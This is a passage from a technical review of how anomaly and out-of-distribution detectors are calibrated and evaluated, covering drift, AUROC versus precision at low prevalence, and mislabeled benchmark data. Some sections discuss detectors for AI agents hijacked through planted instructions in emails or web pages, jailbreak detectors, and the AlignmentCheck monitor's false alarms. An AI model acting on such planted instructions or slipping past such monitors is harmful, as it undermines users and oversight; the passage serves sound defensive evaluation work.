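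In tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a detector combining eleven scores caught 97% to 98% of the anomalies in each of four sets. A detector using only one score, the energy of the classifier's output, caught 73% to 81%. The combined detector's consistency is an advantage when nobody knows which anomalies will appear. However, an operator who can check only 1,000 alarms per million inputs needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in these tests.

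An operator can also merge the scores first and then calibrate the merged score. If they fix the merging rule beforehand, they need only one set of held-out normal inputs and don't have to divide α, because there is only one score to threshold. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, convert each p-value to a position on a bell curve and merge these with a rule that largely stops normal-looking scores from canceling anomalous ones. They report better detection than four standard rules, including Fisher's. Their derivation assumes the scores are independent, though they don't expect this to be true. If it is false, the rule may detect fewer anomalies, but calibration on held-out normal inputs still limits the false alarms.

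### Drift

All these guarantees assume that live normal inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Deng states that his guarantee does not cover a change in the source. The source can change while the operator still considers the inputs normal, for example when cameras age, users change their habits or developers update the model.

The stricter the threshold, the more a given change matters. The table shows the bell-curve model with the scores of all normal inputs raised by a fraction of a standard deviation and the anomalies' scores unchanged.

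| Rise in normal scores | False alarms per million, threshold set for 5% | False alarms per million, threshold set for 0.01% | Detection rate after recalibration to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 126,000 | 640 | 18% |
| 1 standard deviation | 260,000 | 3,300 | 8% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by five at the lenient threshold and by 33 at the strict one. Drift that affects only a small share of inputs can also add many false alarms. If a new type of camera supplies 0.1% of the stream and the detector flags all its images, that adds 1,000 false alarms per million inputs, ten times the original number.

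Downward drift is harder to notice because the drop in alarms looks like a quiet day to the staff. If a failing sensor lowers all scores, including those of anomalies, by half a standard deviation, false alarms at the strict threshold fall from 100 to about 12 and the detection rate drops from 33% to 18%.

Recalibration means scoring a new set of normal inputs from the changed source and computing the threshold again. This restores the limit on false alarms until the source changes again. It doesn't restore the detection rate, as the last column of the table shows. That requires a better detector, because the normal inputs now lie closer to the anomalies.

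Recalibration is also slow because somebody has to confirm that the new inputs are normal. A stream of a million inputs a day supplies 30,000 in 43 minutes, but checking them at one minute each takes 500 hours. If the operator skips the check, about three anomalies will remain in the calibration set, which can push the threshold up. A sudden increase in low p-values can be a sign that recalibration is due, but a wave of real anomalies causes the same increase, and somebody has to examine the alarms to tell which has happened.

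### The detection rate has no guarantee

None of these methods limits the number of missed anomalies. Magesh and colleagues explain that such a limit is impossible without prior knowledge of the anomalies that may occur. The conformal guarantee holds for any score, including a random number, so a detector that scored inputs at random would meet a limit of 1 false alarm in 10,000 normal inputs but catch only 1 in 10,000 anomalies.

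With real scores, the share of anomalies caught depends on the data. In tests by Bates and colleagues, the same detector, procedure and bound caught 98% of the anomalies in a data set from space shuttle sensors and almost none in a collection of object images.

The detection rate can also vary a lot between calibrations of one detector. Deng ran a detector three times on the same 33 images of small defects, each time using different normal images to build the detector and set the threshold. Its AUROC, which also covered other defects, averaged 0.974 and varied by about 0.006 between runs, but the number of small defects it caught ranged from 15 to 29.

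## Experiments that re-score detectors at fixed thresholds and low prevalence

Calibrating a detector's threshold on normal inputs limits its false alarms, but researchers still have to find out how many anomalies it catches at that threshold and what fraction of its alarms would be correct if anomalies were rare.

### One threshold for several kinds of anomaly

In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two image detectors that treat CIFAR-10 photographs as normal. One was ODIN, using the model its inventors released. The other was SNGP, a network designed to become less certain as an image gets further from the training images. For each detector, they chose the threshold that flags 5% of normal images and used the same threshold on three sets of anomalies: Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN (house numbers).

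| Anomalies | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: anomalies missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

An operator who had tested ODIN only on Tiny ImageNet would expect it to catch 96 of every 100 anomalies, but it would catch 49 if the anomalies were house numbers.

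AUROC predicts these misses fairly well. If in-distribution and anomalous scores followed two bell curves of equal width, ODIN would miss 11% of LSUN and 44% of SVHN, and SNGP would miss 14% of Tiny ImageNet. AUROC could still mislead a reader, because 0.899 sounds respectable even though the detector misses half the anomalies.

Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors used the same threshold for every anomaly set because benchmarks often let it change from one set to the next. With FPR95, the threshold changes this way only in the anomaly-positive version. The miss rates in the table are normal-positive FPR95 values, and ODIN's 4.3% matches its headline result from 2017.

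They also set the threshold using known anomalies, choosing the point at which ODIN missed CIFAR-100 images as often as it wrongly flagged normal ones. ODIN then missed only 17.0% of the house numbers, but it flagged 19.6% of normal images. In a million inputs that included 100 house numbers, it would catch 34 more of them than before and raise about 146,000 more false alarms, or about 4,300 for each extra anomaly caught.

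AUROC can be a much worse guide than it was for ODIN. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that use a language model's activations to find jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. Some families of jailbreak had a high AUROC but a low detection rate at the chosen threshold. In several of these cases, detection would have been substantially higher if the scores had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC. Changing the sample of reference prompts used to fit and calibrate the detector hardly moved the overall AUROC, but it could substantially change the detection rate for the same jailbreaks.

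### Hijacked agents at 2% prevalence

Abbasi and colleagues included prevalence in their evaluation of detectors for hijacked AI agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent must then use its tools to carry out the attack, for example by sending a payment, so the record of its tool calls may reveal the attack. Most of the detectors learned from labeled attacks, so they are not OOD detectors in the strict sense, but their precision is calculated the same way.

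The main test set came from AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent sessions. The test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 normal ones. The normal sessions included 225 hard negatives, which resemble attacks. The thresholds were set in advance to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
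| Logistic regression on tool counts and behavior | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the calls in order | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Classifier that reads the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | none in 825 | at least 77% |

On the test set, about 80% of the logistic regression's alarms were correct. But among 1,000 sessions of which 20 were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alarms, and 188 of them would be false, or 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

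The text classifier did well on AgentDrift, but it had learned patterns from the templates used to generate the benchmark. Each category of session had its own template, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary normal sessions in the training data and in 5% of the hijacked ones. When Abbasi's team tested the same classifier on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents, its AUROC was 0.52.

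The precision figures for 2% prevalence come from reweighting the test results with Bayes' theorem, a method that uses all 831 hijacked sessions. Discarding hijacked sessions to reach the same prevalence would leave only 17. A detection rate of 77% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when estimated from 17 sessions and 1.5 points when estimated from 831. The earlier version of the study had a much wider interval because it discarded sessions. Reweighting doesn't make the false-alarm rate more certain, because both methods use the same 825 normal sessions.

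### The choice of normal inputs

The logistic regression wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary normal sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at 2% prevalence was therefore 11.7% when all normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for the benchmark's mix, in which 27% of normal sessions are hard negatives. If hard negatives made up 5% of an operator's normal sessions, precision would be about 10.7%.

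Replacing ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as making attacks about 3.3 times rarer. To predict precision, an operator therefore needs to know how many innocent sessions look like attacks, as well as how many sessions are attacks. The number of innocent sessions that look like attacks may be easier to estimate, because it requires only a sample of normal sessions.

In a more extreme case, from the lunar-lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, one detector measures how quickly similar flight paths drift apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared its scores after a disturbance with its scores earlier in the same flight. The AUROC was 0.539, close to chance, when they compared the scores after a disturbance with scores from the same moment in an undisturbed flight. The detector's scores tend to rise during any flight, so even without a disturbance it separated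 late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

### Unfamiliar tools and new cameras

Normal inputs can also change after the operator sets the threshold. Abbasi's team simulated this by hiding tool names from the detectors at test time, as if the agent had started using new tools. With every name hidden, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold. Even if the detector caught every attack, its precision at 2% prevalence would be at most 3%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.879 to 0.787.

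The cause is sessions with only new tools, which were absent from training. The logistic regression counts the agent's calls to each tool from the training data, so these sessions have a count of zero for every tool. In tests on entirely new domains, such as medicine or coding, the zeros alone multiplied the detector's odds of an attack by five to seven, compared with an average training session. The neural network did even worse, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when all names were hidden. But a version trained with a random 20% of tool names replaced by "unknown" kept its rate between 5% and 7%.

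Resetting the threshold was less effective than this change in training. When the team reset it using 200 unlabeled sessions from a new domain to restore the original share of alarms, the logistic regression still wrongly flagged 22% to 31% of normal sessions, depending on the domain. The neural network's detection rate dropped to between 12% and 27%.

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) found that a new camera can have a similar effect on a simple video detector. He used standard image networks to turn each frame of surveillance footage into a list of numbers, then scored each frame by its distance from the five most similar normal frames. He tested four networks on every pairing of four collections of footage. The average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal and test frames came from the same collection and 0.499 when they came from different ones. Switching to the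 Mahalanobis distance made almost no difference on the three collections where he tried it.

Rashidi reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour at a threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames. The calculation doesn't use prevalence, so this figure isn't an effect of rare anomalies. At the assumed 10 frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so this amounts to flagging about 89% of normal frames. Flagging 90% of frames at random would also catch 90% of the anomalies, and would raise 32,400 false alarms in an hour of normal footage. The median for new footage alone was 32,456, which is no better than random flagging.

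Three quarters of the tests behind the overall median used footage from a different collection than the training footage. Most operators can avoid this harsher condition, because this type of detector needs only normal footage for training and they can usually record some with each new camera. In tests within one collection, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, or 73% of normal frames. That rate is still unusable, but it is roughly what the bell-curve model predicts for an AUROC of 0.704, so the problem is again a weak detector.

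Rarity would become the main problem if the detector were much better. In the same model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 that catches 90% of anomalous frames raises about 800 false alarms an hour. With the threshold set to allow only one false alarm an hour, it would catch only 23% of anomalous frames. Counting frames exaggerates the workload, since a guard would treat an alarm lasting a hundred frames as one event. But a detector that flags 89% of frames would keep the alarm on almost continuously.

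### When another metric picks a different detector

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble of five scores from three existing detectors with the best single score. The test set was 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic photographs of faces, with the synthetic ones as the anomalies. Both methods classified 94.7% of the images correctly. The ensemble caught more of the synthetic images, 96.0% against 90.1%, and had a slightly higher F1 score. But it wrongly flagged 66 real photographs, while the single score flagged seven. At the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, the single score's precision would be 56.5% and the ensemble's 12.8%.

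The reversal that Singh's team report from the balanced test set holds for F1 score and detection rate but not for AUROC or precision, both of which already favored the single detector on the balanced set (AUROC was 0.996 to 0.990). The size of the gap is also uncertain because there were only seven false alarms. That count is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which puts the single detector's precision between 39% and 76%, ahead of the ensemble throughout that range.

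Elsewhere in the same results, the detector with the higher AUROC has the lower precision. The team also refitted the ensemble on the face images, testing it only on faces left out of each fit. Its AUROC rose to 0.9985, above the single detector's, but its precision at 1% prevalence works out to about 33%, well below the single detector's 56.5%. The thresholds explain much of the gap in precision. Both detectors flag images at a score of 0.5, where the refitted ensemble catches about 98% of synthetic images and flags about 2% of real ones. With a stricter threshold, it might well catch more synthetic images than the single detector at the same false-alarm rate.

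None of these figures can be assumed to hold for other images. In a sample of 250 images from each class, all the real photographs had one JPEG compression setting and all the synthetic ones another, so a detector could have separated them by compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, neither the single detector nor the original ensemble was distinguishable from chance. At chance, precision equals prevalence, so it would be 1% instead of 56.5%.

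Abbasi's team also found detectors with almost the same AUROC and very different precision. They tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the monitor's own rule for raising alarms, the Llama version wrongly flagged 17.3% of normal sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. At 2% prevalence, precision was 9.6% for the Llama version and 32.0% for the Claude version, though the Claude figure is imprecise, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because there were only 392 normal sessions. On AgentDrift, the Claude version had the lower precision, 5.4% against 7.3%.

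The best evidence in favor of AUROC comes from the lunar lander. Mittag's team tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance and reported AUROC and FPR95, with anomalies as positives. For eight of the nine disturbances, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR95. The exception was a fault that exaggerates the lander's movements only when the main engine fires. On that fault, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.636) had an FPR95 of 88%, and the detector with the lowest FPR95 (76%) had an AUROC of 0.489, so both performed poorly. When averaged over all disturbances, the two metrics gave the same ranking of the eight detectors, except that sixth and seventh place were swapped. The FPR95s of those two detectors differed by 0.1 percentage points.

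AUROC is a reasonable way to pick a detector when the candidates differ widely, as they did here, with averages from 0.495 to 0.874. It is less reliable for choosing between two good detectors, such as those for synthetic faces, and it can't replace an error rate. The best detectors for a stuck engine control and for constantly exaggerated movements had similar AUROCs, 0.919 and 0.927, but their FPR95s were 51% and 17%.

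Agreement with FPR95 is a weak test of AUROC for anyone worried about false alarms. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, and in these tests that threshold often flagged a large share of normal steps. AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors the same way even when the ranking is different at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Mittag's team also measured how long each detector took to raise an alarm at a threshold set on normal flights. On four disturbances, the detector with the highest AUROC was one that predicts the lander's next state and scores the prediction error. It took between 297 and 334 steps on average, where 334 means it raised no alarm before the flight ended. When movements were constantly exaggerated, it took 297 steps, while a detector based on statistics of recent readings took 27, with a slightly lower AUROC (0.899 instead of 0.927).

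This comparison isn't entirely fair to the slower detector. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal step, while most of the others used a high percentile of the normal scores. A lower threshold would shorten its detection delay but raise its false-alarm rate. To show that AUROC had ranked the wrong detector higher, the team would have to compare delays at equal false-alarm rates.

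### Assumed prevalence and chosen anomalies

In all the calculations for rare anomalies, the researchers assumed the prevalence and applied it to error rates from a test set where anomalies were common. For example, the rate of 20 hijacked sessions per 1,000 was assumed, not observed in real sessions. Huang and his co-authors showed that the formula itself is sound by using each data set's own error rates in their tests on economic announcements. But error rates from a test set may not apply to the stream that an operator sees.

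Detection rates depend heavily on which anomalies researchers choose, and sometimes on how severe those anomalies are. Mittag's team varied the strength of the lander's exaggerated movements on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.1, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.608 and an FPR95 of 70%. At 0.8, the setting that produced the AUROC of 0.927, the FPR95 was 17%. An operator has no reason to expect faults of strength 0.8. The choice of anomalies matters even more for deliberate attacks, because attackers can look for the kind that a detector misses. The attackers in Abbasi's tests did not adapt to the detector.

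Showing that a detector works at low prevalence takes many more normal inputs than showing that it fails. The logistic regression raised about 158 false alarms, a rate of 19.2%, which is ample evidence that most of its alarms would be false at low prevalence. The text classifier raised no false alarms on 825 normal sessions, so by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.36%. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, its precision could then be anywhere from about 2% to 100%, even on sessions just like those in the test.

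## Audits of the normal and anomalous data used in tests

Measuring a detector's error rate requires assuming that the test inputs labeled as anomalies are anomalies and that the rest are normal. Researchers who checked popular image collections by hand found many mislabeled images in both groups.

### Known classes in the anomaly sets

Large tests of image detectors mostly use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. For the anomalies, researchers usually take another collection and drop the classes that ImageNet-1K also has. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked how well this works. They drew 400 random images from each of eleven anomaly sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 classes. They counted an image as normal if any such object was visible, even in the background, and left unclear images out of the count.

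| Anomaly set | Share of images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so Places and Species are very likely above one half.

Some of the errors come from overlapping classes. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay, while the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's mushrooms. Other images contain a known object by chance, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Comparing class names would catch the hayfield overlap, but it would miss objects that appear by chance.

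Later papers report the same problem. *COSTARR* (2025) excludes sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found people and dining tables, both known classes, in the anomaly sets for systems that locate objects in images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different error, in which a benchmark labels a class anomalous but leaves its images in the data that define normal. This can invert the scores, because the detector has learned that those images are normal.

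### What contamination does to a perfect detector

Suppose that a fraction c of the test's anomalies are really normal inputs, and that they score like any other normal input. With probability 1 − c, a randomly chosen supposed anomaly is real, and it scores higher than a random normal input with probability A, the detector's true AUROC. With probability c both inputs are normal, and either is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

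measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c/2.

At c = 0.5, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.75. The activation-distance detector, with a true AUROC of 0.99, gets 0.745. The same reasoning gives both versions of FPR95 for a perfect detector:

| Mislabeled share c | AUROC | FPR95, normal-positive (anomalies missed) | FPR95, anomaly-positive (normal inputs flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
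| 5% | 0.975 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 19% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 47.5% | 90% |

The last column rises steeply because the detector has to flag 95% of the contaminated set. When half the set is mislabeled, the detector has to flag nine in ten of the mislabeled inputs to reach 95%, and therefore nine in ten of all normal inputs.

For Places and Species, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of about 0.70 and 0.72, but the best of 21 detectors tested in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.946 and 0.884. The mislabeled images therefore can't score like typical normal images. If B is the probability that a mislabeled image scores higher than a random normal one, measured AUROC is (1 − c) × A + c × B. Even with A at its maximum of 1, B would have to be about 0.91 on Places and 0.80 on Species to produce these results. A likely reason is that ImageNet photographs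 usually show their object prominently, while many of the mislabeled images show it small or partly hidden.

The simple formula therefore overstates the damage on these sets. It also can't explain a change in rankings, because with B at one half, contamination shrinks the gap between two detectors but keeps their order. In practice B differs between detectors and tends to be lower for those that recognize known objects well. If c is 0.4, a detector with A = 0.95 and B = 0.6 has a measured AUROC of 0.81, while a worse detector with A = 0.92 and B = 0.8 has one of 0.87.

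Bitterwolf and his co-authors show how this happens with a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, that has oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognized the oranges with high confidence, so the detector based on it did not flag the image, which was scored as a miss. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector flagged the image, which was scored as a correct detection.

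### NINCO and the change in rankings

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They compared the definition of each candidate class with those of the ImageNet classes. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions displayed to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed all images in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about.

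Several detectors ranked differently on NINCO than they did on average across the older sets. For one image classifier, ViM, which combines activations with the classifier's outputs, had been the best detector. On NINCO the Mahalanobis detector was best, missing 27.5% of anomalies on average at the threshold that lets 95% of normal images pass. A variant of the Mahalanobis detector rose from sixth place to second.

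NINCO's anomalies differ from those in the older sets and are also cleaner, so this comparison alone can't show that contamination caused the changes. A better test is to remove the mislabeled images from the older sets and measure again. In the Species sample, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses were images with ImageNet objects. On all four sets in the comparison, cleaning also lowered the miss rate more for the Mahalanobis detector than for the weaker baseline, which uses the top class probability, so contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage.

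Results varied widely around the average of 27.5%. The Mahalanobis detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. With another classifier, the same method failed to flag any completely black images, which a broken camera could well produce. Bitterwolf's team recommend publishing the result for each class, so that readers can look up the anomalies that matter to them.

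### Near and far anomalies

Benchmarks often sort anomaly sets into near and far. According to *OpenOOD*, near sets differ from the normal data only in what the images show, while far sets also differ visibly in style. For example, if the normal data are CIFAR-10's small photographs of objects, small photographs of other objects are near, and handwritten digits and house numbers are far.

ImageNet's classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort anomalies by content. In OpenOOD v1.5, they instead sorted the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them. NINCO and SSB-hard went into the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O into the far group. A grouping based on measured difficulty can become outdated as classifiers improve. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same collections in 2026 with a much stronger classifier, and added 655 anomalies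 that they had found inside ImageNet itself, which they call Fi-ImageNet-1k:

| Anomaly set | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Anomalies missed with 95% of normal images passing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 65.0% | 0.842 |

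Each figure comes from the detector, out of 21, that did best on that set and metric. Textures is now harder than NINCO, even though Textures is a far set and NINCO is a near one. Mislabeled images may explain part of this, since about a quarter of the Textures sample contained ImageNet objects.

The average miss rate over the five OpenOOD sets is 15.6%, but it rises to 28.4% if Fi-ImageNet-1k replaces iNaturalist. Averages also depend on how the sets are weighted. The best AUROCs on the two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, come from different detectors. They average 0.947 if each set counts equally and 0.931 if each image does, because SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images. These averages predict the detection rate in use only if the operator's anomalies come in the same proportions.

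### Anomalies among the normal images

Most ImageNet benchmarks take their normal test images from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. The ReImageNet project relabeled all of these and couldn't assign 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. For Fi-ImageNet-1k, two annotators later judged each of the 2,597 independently, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them for the disputed cases. They agreed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labeled "electric ray". Another 962 contained one of the 1,000 classes, and 980 remained ambiguous.

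The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. A perfect detector would flag them all, so its false-alarm rate would be 1.3% in a test that counts them as normal. Nobody can verify a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on such data without first removing these images.

At the threshold that lets 95% of normal images pass, every detector that an operator could actually use missed at least 51% of these images. One reason is selection, since people had already mistaken each image for an ImageNet class. Another is that the images came through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector can't recognize them by their source or style, as it might with NINCO. The results don't separate the two effects. An operator's anomalies often arrive through the same camera as the normal inputs, but most of them won't be images that people have already mislabeled.

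### The odd inputs that a clean test leaves out

Cleaning the test data makes a comparison between detectors fairer, but it can make false alarms look rarer than they will be in use. Rozumnyi's team left the 980 ambiguous images out of their experiments. An operator can't exclude such images, because blurred pictures and pictures with no clear object still arrive and may trigger alarms. If they made up 2% of a live stream, as they did of the validation set, and the detector flagged one in twenty of them, they would add 1,000 false alarms per million inputs, ten times the total allowed by a target of 1 in 10,000.

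Tests on AI agents also require a decision about which sessions count as normal. For AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues had 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded, 392 without an attack and 4,987 in which an attack failed. They scored the failed attacks separately, so their false-alarm rates on AgentDojo cover only the 392 sessions without an attack. Some operators would consider an alarm about a failed attack false, while others would want to know about the attempt. The sample of successful attacks is also narrow, because 81.3% of them were against a single version of GPT-4o.

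An overall false-alarm rate may also hide large differences between groups of inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are in a language that the detector has rarely seen, and it flags 5% of those and 0.05% of all others. The overall rate is about 0.1%, but half of the false alarms fall on that 1% of inputs. A random calibration set of 30,000 would contain only about 300 inputs in that language. Even if none of them triggered an alarm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the group's false-alarm rate. The operator would have to collect more inputs in that language to measure the group's rate or set a separate threshold for it.

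### Unnoticed anomalies in calibration logs

Logs of live traffic are a natural source of calibration data because they contain the odd inputs that benchmarks lack, but they may also contain anomalies that nobody has noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that such anomalies make conformal calibration too conservative if they score above the threshold more often than the target false-alarm rate α. The false-alarm rate then stays below α, but the detector misses more anomalies. The condition holds for any reasonably accurate detector, unless somebody has designed the anomalies to score low.

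How many more it misses depends on the ratio of contamination to α. With a large log, the threshold lies where a share α of the logged inputs score higher. If a fraction c of the log is anomalous, then

α = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR,

so the detection rate for anomalies like those in the log can't exceed α/c. With one anomaly per 1,000 logged inputs and a target of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 10%, however good the detector is. A log of 30,000 inputs would contain about 30 anomalies, and the threshold would be the third-highest score. A perfect detector gives the 30 highest scores to the anomalies, so its threshold would lie near the top of the anomalies' own range.

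For the activation-distance detector with a target of 1 in 10,000, the bell-curve model gives:

| Anomalies in the log | False alarms per million normal inputs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | fewer than 1 | 1% |

If the log is a random sample of the running example's stream, one input in 10,000 is an anomaly and the loss is small. The higher rates could occur if the log covers a period with a faulty sensor or an attack. The staff might not notice the problem. If one in 1,000 inputs in the log is an anomaly, then on a day with a million inputs and 100 anomalies, the detector would raise about 12 alarms, 10 of them correct, and miss the other 90 anomalies.

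Deleting the highest scores from the log without looking at the inputs removes normal inputs as well as anomalies. In the same model, only about 15 of the 30 highest scores in the log of 30,000 belong to anomalies. Deleting all 30 would lower the threshold enough to raise the false-alarm rate to about 580 per million, nearly six times the target.

Bashari and colleagues propose checking a small number of the highest-scoring inputs by hand, such as the top 50, and deleting only the confirmed anomalies. At one minute per input, this takes 50 minutes, while checking the whole log would take 500 hours. It would find about 18 of the 30 anomalies in the example, and the others score too low to affect the threshold. In their experiments on real data, the method improved detection most when the target rate was low and the log contained few anomalies.

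Privacy rules may prevent even this check. Calibration needs only the scores, so an operator can delete each input as soon as the detector has scored it. But then nobody can later check whether the highest scores came from anomalies, or compute new scores when the model changes. The operator can avoid this by using only inputs from people who agree to have them stored, but those inputs may differ from everyone else's, which would violate an assumption of the conformal guarantee.

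A curated set avoids the privacy problem and has more reliable labels, but it is less varied than the logs. Where the rules allow it, an operator can set the threshold on a partly checked log and use curated anomalies to estimate what the detector would catch at that threshold.

### Tuning on the anomalies used for testing

Zhang and co-authors point out that in several earlier papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, researchers chose detector settings using the test data, including its anomalies. An operator can't tune a detector on anomalies that haven't occurred yet, so such results are likely to be too optimistic. The first version of OpenOOD had a related fault because the anomalies used to train some detectors came from the same classes as the test anomalies, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

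OpenOOD v1.5 provides anomalies for tuning from classes that don't appear in the test. For CIFAR-10, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The separation is incomplete because the other classes of Tiny ImageNet serve as test anomalies, and their images presumably share the style of the tuning images.

Pretraining can also expose a model to the test anomalies. *ICONIC-444* (2026) notes that developers frequently pretrain image classifiers on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection and also the source of one of the cleaned anomaly sets. The classifier may then have learned classes that the detector is supposed to flag as anomalous. The evidence that this matters is weak so far. Bitterwolf's team compared NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k to those that don't, and found that pretrained models had no substantial extra advantage on the overlapping classes.

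Rozumnyi's team chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each anomaly set, which is another way of tuning on the test data. They did this deliberately, to show that their images are hard even for the best detector. An operator has to choose one detector in advance, and so should expect to miss more anomalies than the team's figures suggest.

### Decisions that remain with the operator

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong and show whether the errors favor one detector, but auditors make mistakes too. ReImageNet's annotators labeled 474 images as outside all 1,000 classes, but the annotators for Fi-ImageNet-1k found one of those classes in 197 of them.

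The result also depends on what the auditors count as normal. Bitterwolf's team treat a photograph of the sky as normal if it contains a small airplane. This makes sense for a classifier that should find any known object, but an operator whose system has to name the main subject might want an alarm. (Whether a detector should flag a known class in an unfamiliar style is a separate dispute.)

Operators cannot learn from a benchmark audit how common each kind of input will be in deployment. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi's team examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that contained both classes, and none varied that share. Operators have to estimate the share from live traffic, which provides far more information about normal inputs than about anomalies because anomalies are so rare.

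## Experiments that count model errors instead of dataset membership

Suppose a classifier correctly names the bird in a blurred photograph, but the detector flags the photograph. The alarm is correct if blurred photographs count as anomalies, but false if the detector is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes. Several groups of researchers have retested detectors with the classifier's mistakes as the positive class, and some of the rankings changed.

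### One detector under two definitions

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. A classifier with different weights makes different mistakes, so its perfect detector is different too, whereas the label "out of distribution" depends only on the data.

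A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 ordinary photographs and 100 unusual ones, which show known classes but are blurred or badly lit. The classifier labels 960 of the ordinary photographs and 20 of the unusual ones correctly. The activation-distance detector flags 95 unusual photographs, including 19 of the 20 that the classifier labels correctly. It also flags 50 ordinary photographs, 10 of which the classifier mislabels.

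| | Unusual inputs as positives | Classifier errors as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to flag | 100 | 120 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 86 |
| False alarms | 50 | 59 |
| Misses | 5 | 34 |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 72% |

Both columns describe the same 145 alarms. Counting model errors instead of dataset membership turns 19 correct alarms into false ones and 10 false alarms into correct ones. The number of misses changes most, because the detector did not flag 30 ordinary photographs that the classifier got wrong.

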